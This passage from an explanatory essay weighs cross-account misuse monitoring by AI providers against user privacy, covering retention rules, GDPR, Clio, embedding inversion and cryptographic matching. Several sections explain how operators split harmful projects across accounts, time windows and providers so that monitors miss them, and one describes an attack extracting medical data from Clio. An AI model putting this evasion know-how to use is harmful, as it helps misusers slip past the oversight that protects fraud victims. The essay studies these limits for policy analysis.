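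The platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using new identities. Anthropic learned more from the activity after the ban than from its first investigation. It found that the platform was sending sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models, and that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic might have learned this sooner if it had watched longer before acting, but the researchers would also have kept their access.

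A provider can sometimes avoid the dilemma by refusing dangerous requests while continuing to watch the account. This works when a user asks for something harmful in itself, but not in the fraud project, where each request is harmless on its own and an unexplained refusal might alert the operator.

### Sharing between providers

Operators often use more than one company's models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to edit profile pictures. The second and third companies saw only short replies and pictures, so they were even less likely than Anthropic to recognise the deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that a Chinese influence operator used several models, and that such activity is seldom limited to one platform.

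Other companies also see evidence that an AI provider lacks. Anthropic followed a Russian espionage group that used Claude to build its tools and delivered some of them through hotel Wi-Fi. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on the same delivery method. Google has published a tracker of distillation attacks on AI models. Every provider can read public reports like these, but operators can read them too.

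Private warnings can be more specific. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to its service after earlier violations. Anthropic then searched its records and found an account producing batches of 50 political posts meant to look spontaneous. In other cases, Anthropic has shared web domains, network addresses, social media accounts and descriptions of how an operator works. About 70 fake news sites had the same hosting identifier, which tied them to a single operator, so a company that received the identifier could check for all of them at once.

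The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, offers a more formal channel. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. The announcement did not include the number of operators exposed through such sharing.

Competition law limits what rivals can safely exchange. A list of malicious web addresses reveals little about a company's business, but details of customers, prices or planned releases could help rivals avoid competing. It is also riskier for companies to decide jointly to exclude a customer than for one to warn the others and let each investigate and decide for itself. The Kenyan case followed the safer pattern, since OpenAI supplied a tip and Anthropic made its own decision.

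Sharing is also least useful for the campaigns that are hardest to detect. If the fraud operator gets the web page from one provider and the email text from another, neither provider has a reason to warn the other about an ordinary request. The providers could compare all their customers' details, perhaps in a form that hides the names, but a match would show only that someone uses two AI services, as many people do.

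## What cross-account monitoring costs in privacy

A provider that judges each conversation separately can delete it as soon as the monitor has finished. To link conversations, it has to keep something from each one until the next arrives. It cannot know in advance which users are running campaigns, so it has to keep this data for every user.

Stored text can reach people other than the provider's reviewers. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI normally removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Stored text can also be stolen. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the security firm Dragos sent out nearly two million bait prompts and found three AI providers that had been breached. McDaniel works for a company that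 sells tools for protecting passwords and keys.

Joining records also creates information that no single record contained. Suppose someone writes reports from a work account in their own name and asks about a cancer drug from a private account under another name. If the provider links the accounts by device, its records show that a named employee may have cancer. A correct link can also harm a journalist with a confidential source or someone hiding from a violent partner, who may have good reason to keep their accounts separate.

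False links cause suspicion by association, as in the earlier example of the student's sister who ended up in the fraud operator's group.

### The argument for joining records

The case for cross-account monitoring rests on four premises:

1. Some serious harm is visible only when a provider joins records.
2. Joining them catches enough of that harm.
3. No less intrusive measure would do as well.
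4. The errors are tolerable for the people wrongly flagged.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that some harm is visible only in aggregate. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Harm can also leave evidence elsewhere, such as in a victim's mail system, but that evidence appears after the damage. Many of the campaigns Anthropic has described included openly malicious requests, but they may not be typical, because a provider is most likely to catch campaigns with obvious clues. The experiments on split projects support the companies' claim more directly, since models supplied the pieces of projects that they refused as a whole. Nobody has published a count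 of how often real operators split projects this way.

It is harder to show that joining records catches enough misuse to justify the loss of privacy. An operator who is careful to look harmless in every session may also use different cards and devices. Everyone would then lose some privacy so that the provider could catch mostly careless operators. Careless operators do real harm too, and avoiding every link between accounts takes time and money. But joining records helps only with campaigns that a stateless monitor would have missed. In Brown and colleagues' simulated traffic, those were about 11 campaigns in 100 at the same rate of false alarms.

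A provider could first try less intrusive measures, such as verifying the identity of people who want its most dangerous capabilities, remembering each account's history without linking accounts, or linking accounts only after one triggers an alert. None of these would stop the fraud project, which uses ordinary requests from three accounts and triggers no alert. But biological weapons are a stronger reason for monitoring than phishing, and a provider concerned mainly with them could link only conversations about relevant biology. The third premise is therefore much easier to defend for narrow monitoring than for a search through all traffic.

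Suppose ten of a million accounts each run a campaign. By joining records across accounts, the provider catches six of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless accounts. That is about 1,000 people, or 167 for each campaign it catches. Many would be chemists, security testers or novelists, and the detector may flag them again next month. A defender of monitoring can reply that the response need not be severe. Giving 167 people more cautious answers may be justified if it stops a serious attack, but reading their private conversations or closing the accounts they work with is much harder to justify.

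### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, including chat logs tied to a person's account. Its purpose limitation rule says a company must collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. OpenAI's privacy policy for European users lists monitoring content to prevent misuse as one of its purposes. One version of Anthropic's privacy policy also allows the company to train safety models on flagged conversations.

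Even when a provider has stated a purpose, the rules on data minimisation and storage limitation let it hold only the data that the purpose requires, and only for as long as the purpose requires it. A provider that wanted to keep every conversation for a year would have to explain why 30 days would not be enough.

The provider also needs a legal basis. The most likely one is legitimate interests, which applies only if the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights of the people affected do not outweigh it. The first condition is easy to meet because the regulation names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The other two raise much the same questions as the third and fourth premises. Users can object, and the provider must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

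Legitimate interests alone do not justify processing data about health, religion, sexuality and other sensitive matters, which requires a further exception. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveals such matters indirectly. It would probably cover the link between the work account and the questions about a cancer drug.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Losing an account that someone needs for work might well count as a significant effect. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies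 on it heavily. The rule might therefore still apply to a provider that has a reviewer approve every high score.

Regulators' advice on chatbots has focused on training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published a report on ChatGPT and an opinion on AI models in 2024. The opinion lists fraud detection and better threat detection as examples of interests that may be legitimate. It does not specify how long a provider may keep conversations in order to connect them, or when the provider may link two accounts.

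### How long providers keep conversations

| Service | Ordinary content | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it | Flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven |
| Anthropic's most capable models, business customers | 30 days | Flagged content for longer; zero retention for some eligible customers |
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Up to 30 days in abuse logs | Longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or others from harm |
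| OpenAI's API, zero retention | Not in abuse logs | Images that may show child abuse; customers under special safety terms |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Up to 30 days | None kept for customers approved for modified monitoring |

The Claude consumer terms come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. According to the same article, Anthropic may keep chats in its training systems for up to five years if the user allows training. The business terms come from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the API terms from OpenAI, and the Azure terms from *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025).

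How long a provider keeps content limits which fragments it can compare. If it deletes content after 30 days, no method can compare the text of two fragments sent 45 days apart, because the provider never holds both at once. Suppose the fraud operator asks for the page on day 1, the email text on day 15, the mailing code on day 22 and the hosting on day 36. The provider could link the first three on day 22, but by day 36 it would have deleted the page. If an operator spread seven fragments evenly over 120 days, the provider would never hold more than two at a time.

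Storing flagged content for longer does little to extend this horizon, because a fragment that looks harmless does not get flagged. OpenAI's special safety terms have the same limit. They allow the company to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer to investigate severe risks, but it then keeps only content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. It also notifies the customer in writing beforehand, which could alert an operator.

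### Monitoring text that the provider cannot read

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even from business customers with zero-retention agreements, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that many banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models on these terms, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it.

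Its replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI had already announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert.

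Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, says the system still keeps encrypted records in the customer's storage for 30 days, but only when a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling policy selects it. A classifier is unlikely to refer the harmless-looking fragments of a split project, so keeping them would depend mostly on sampling. If the policy sampled 10% of interactions at random, it would have about a 5% chance of keeping at least two of the fraud project's four fragments, and a one-in-10,000 chance of keeping all four.

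Customer-held storage also makes it harder to compare customers. If an operator had accounts at three companies, the logs would be in three stores, each with its own keys. And if a customer ran the campaign itself, Anthropic's flags would go to the people responsible. OpenAI could still act on the alert's category and severity, but without the text it would struggle to recognise a false alarm. Microsoft warns customers that abuse detection may be less accurate when no human reviews the content.

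These protections are for organisations with special terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero retention has never applied to ChatGPT's free and individual plans. Large companies objected to retention and got it changed, but individual users, such as someone asking a chatbot about an illness, don't have that kind of bargaining power.

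### Clio and the lone operator

Some systems reveal patterns in AI use without showing anyone's conversations. Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in 2024 and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, does this in four main steps:

1. A small language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. An embedding model and a clustering program group the summaries by meaning. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
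3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description of each remaining group.
4. Another model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and a rating of at least 3 is acceptable.

Clio can reveal coordinated misuse if enough accounts take part. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the rules even though no single conversation did.

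The fraud operator would remain hidden. Clio would group each of the four requests with thousands of similar ones, and none of the group descriptions would mention the operator. If Clio somehow put the four requests in a group of their own, it would drop the group under the same minimum-size rule that protects a person with a rare illness.

Clio's privacy protection is imperfect even for harmless users. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could make a local copy of Clio reveal someone's medical history by adding specially written conversations. The test used artificial medical chats mixed with real WildChat conversations. An attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could extract the disease from up to 65% of the medical chats, with nearly 100% precision. The success rate fell when the system analysed more conversations.

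Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It has since let three outside research institutions run studies through the system, and its August 2026 audit reported that testers could not reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider outsiders who add large numbers of conversations. A minimum group size protects people only if the accounts in a group belong to different people, which a provider cannot assume when misuse may be spread over many accounts.

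A mathematical guarantee would make the conflict with detection explicit. Differential privacy, in its simplest form, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result:

*P*(result with the person's data) ≤ *e*^*ε* · *P*(result without it)

A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. If the system would raise an alarm 0.1% of the time when the operator is absent, then with *ε* = 1 it can raise the alarm at most 0.27% of the time when the operator is present. A system that offers everyone this guarantee therefore cannot reliably detect any single person.

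### Keeping scores or embeddings instead of text

A provider could delete the text of conversations and keep only a score or a list of capabilities. It could then look back further than 30 days, but the record would still be a profile, and the user could not check it against the original conversation. Embeddings preserve more of the meaning, so a detector can compare a new request with old ones, but they may also preserve enough to reconstruct the text.

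According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), early inversion attacks recovered the words of a text but not their order. A later method, vec2text, guesses the text and repeatedly corrects the guess by comparing its embedding with the target embedding. Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

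These results do not show how much of a long conversation an attacker could recover. They also count only exact matches, so a reconstruction with one wrong word would be a failure even if it still named the disease. A provider should therefore protect stored embeddings much as it protects text.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that every method it reviews for reconstructing text from embeddings needs either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. Keeping the model private would therefore hinder an outsider who stole only the embeddings, but it would not stop an employee, or a thief who could also use the model.

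Another defence is to add noise to the embedding. *TextCrafter* (2025) describes a conflict between making the text harder to reconstruct and keeping the embedding useful for its task. The conflict is sharper for misuse detection than for sorting texts into broad subjects, because the detector has to detect that a page and an email imitate the same bank, and that detail may also be the private part of an innocent person's request.

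### Matching customers between firms

Two providers may want to know whether they serve the same suspected operator without exchanging customer lists. They could scramble each payment card number with a hash and compare the results, but card numbers are short enough that either firm could guess the other's by hashing many possible numbers and looking for matches. Private set intersection prevents this by having each firm add its own secret.

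In a small example, Firm A has cards 1 and 2, and Firm B has cards 2 and 3. A public rule turns cards 1, 2 and 3 into the numbers 2, 3 and 16, respectively. Firm A's secret number is 3 and Firm B's is 5. Each firm raises its cards' numbers to the power of its secret number, divides the results by 23 and sends only the remainders to the other firm. The other firm then does the same to those remainders with its own secret number.

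| Firm and card | Starting number | After the firm's own secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, card 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A, card 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| B, card 2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| B, card 3 | 16 | 6 | 9 |

Applying the secrets in either order gives the same result, because (*x*³)⁵ = (*x*⁵)³, so card 2 becomes 12 on both lists. The other cards do not match. Real systems use numbers so large that neither firm can work out the other's secret or unmatched cards.

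The method hides customers who do not match, but comparing full customer lists would still reveal everyone who uses both services. If the firms compared only accounts they already suspected, they would reveal fewer people. Suppose a million harmless people and ten misusers use both services. If each firm independently flags 1% of the harmless people and half of the misusers, about 100 harmless people and two or three misusers will match. An operator who uses a different card at each firm will not match.

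The mathematics also doesn't prevent a firm from being dishonest about its list. A firm could add the card or phone number of someone it is curious about and learn whether the other firm suspects them. The firms would need to limit the size of the lists and have someone audit them.

### Revealing a name only after a threshold

A provider can also show investigators only pseudonyms until an account has produced enough evidence to justify identifying the user. Anthropic uses organisational rules to limit access in stages to the conversations it retains from its covered models. By default, its staff cannot read them. After a flag, a small set of approved reviewers may do so, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Users have to trust the company to enforce these rules.

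Cryptography can enforce a threshold more strictly. Suppose the key to an account holder's name is the number 7. A program hides it in the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and releases one point on the line for each suspicious session. Investigators can learn nothing about the key from the first point, (1, 10), because lines through it can have any starting value. The second point, (2, 13), fixes the line, so they can calculate the 7. With more complicated curves, the program can require 10 or 30 points. In 2021, Apple proposed a system to detect child abuse material with a threshold of about 30 images, but dropped the plan after privacy experts objected.

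The scheme has two weaknesses against split projects. First, a session releases a point only if a detector finds it suspicious, so sessions that look harmless release none. Second, each account has its own line, so an operator with three accounts may release one point on each of three lines, which reveals none of the keys. To give all three accounts the same line, the provider would already have to know that they belonged together, which is the link the scheme was meant to postpone.

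### People who change what they ask

Monitoring can affect people whom no detector flags. Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about US government surveillance became public. Views had been rising, but then they fell suddenly and continued to decline. Many of the people who stopped reading the articles were presumably curious about the news.

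The study concerned government surveillance of an encyclopedia's readers, so it cannot show how strongly users would react to an AI company's monitoring. The effect could be larger, since people tell chatbots about their health and relationships, or smaller, since they may already assume that the company keeps everything. Organisations have changed their behaviour in response to Anthropic's retention rule. Individuals would probably lose most by not asking questions that are both sensitive and useful, such as a parent's questions about drugs.

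### Appeals by the wrongly flagged

A wrongly flagged person may lose their account and the work stored in it, have a stranger read their private conversations or, in a few cases, be visited by police. Under its terms, Anthropic can also keep a wrongly flagged conversation and its safety score for years. If later monitoring uses that score, the person is more likely to be wrongly flagged again.

Appeals can correct some errors, but the number that succeed is a poor measure of how many errors there were. Suppose a provider bans 1,010 accounts, of which 1,000 are harmless. If 100 of the harmless users appeal and reviewers reinstate 40, the published figures would show that the provider reversed only 4% of its bans, although 99% were wrong. Users who cannot explain themselves without revealing an illness, a client or a source are among the most likely to give up.

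Privacy protections can make appeals harder. A reviewer cannot reread text that the provider has deleted, and if the customer holds the only readable copy, the reviewer depends on the customer to share it. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI lets customers share relevant content when they appeal. That works for a company with its own logs and security staff, but an employee whose private conversation caused the alert might not want the employer to read it either. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists appeals among the challenges such systems still face.

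Appeals are hardest when the suspicion comes from a link to somebody else. The student's sister could explain every request she had made without addressing the reason for her ban. To do that, she would need to know that her account was linked to a fraud operator's through the student's use of a library computer. The provider could hardly tell her this without disclosing the student's activity and showing operators which details it uses to link accounts. Instead, before closing any account whose own conversations contain no violation, it could have a second reviewer examine the link without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.
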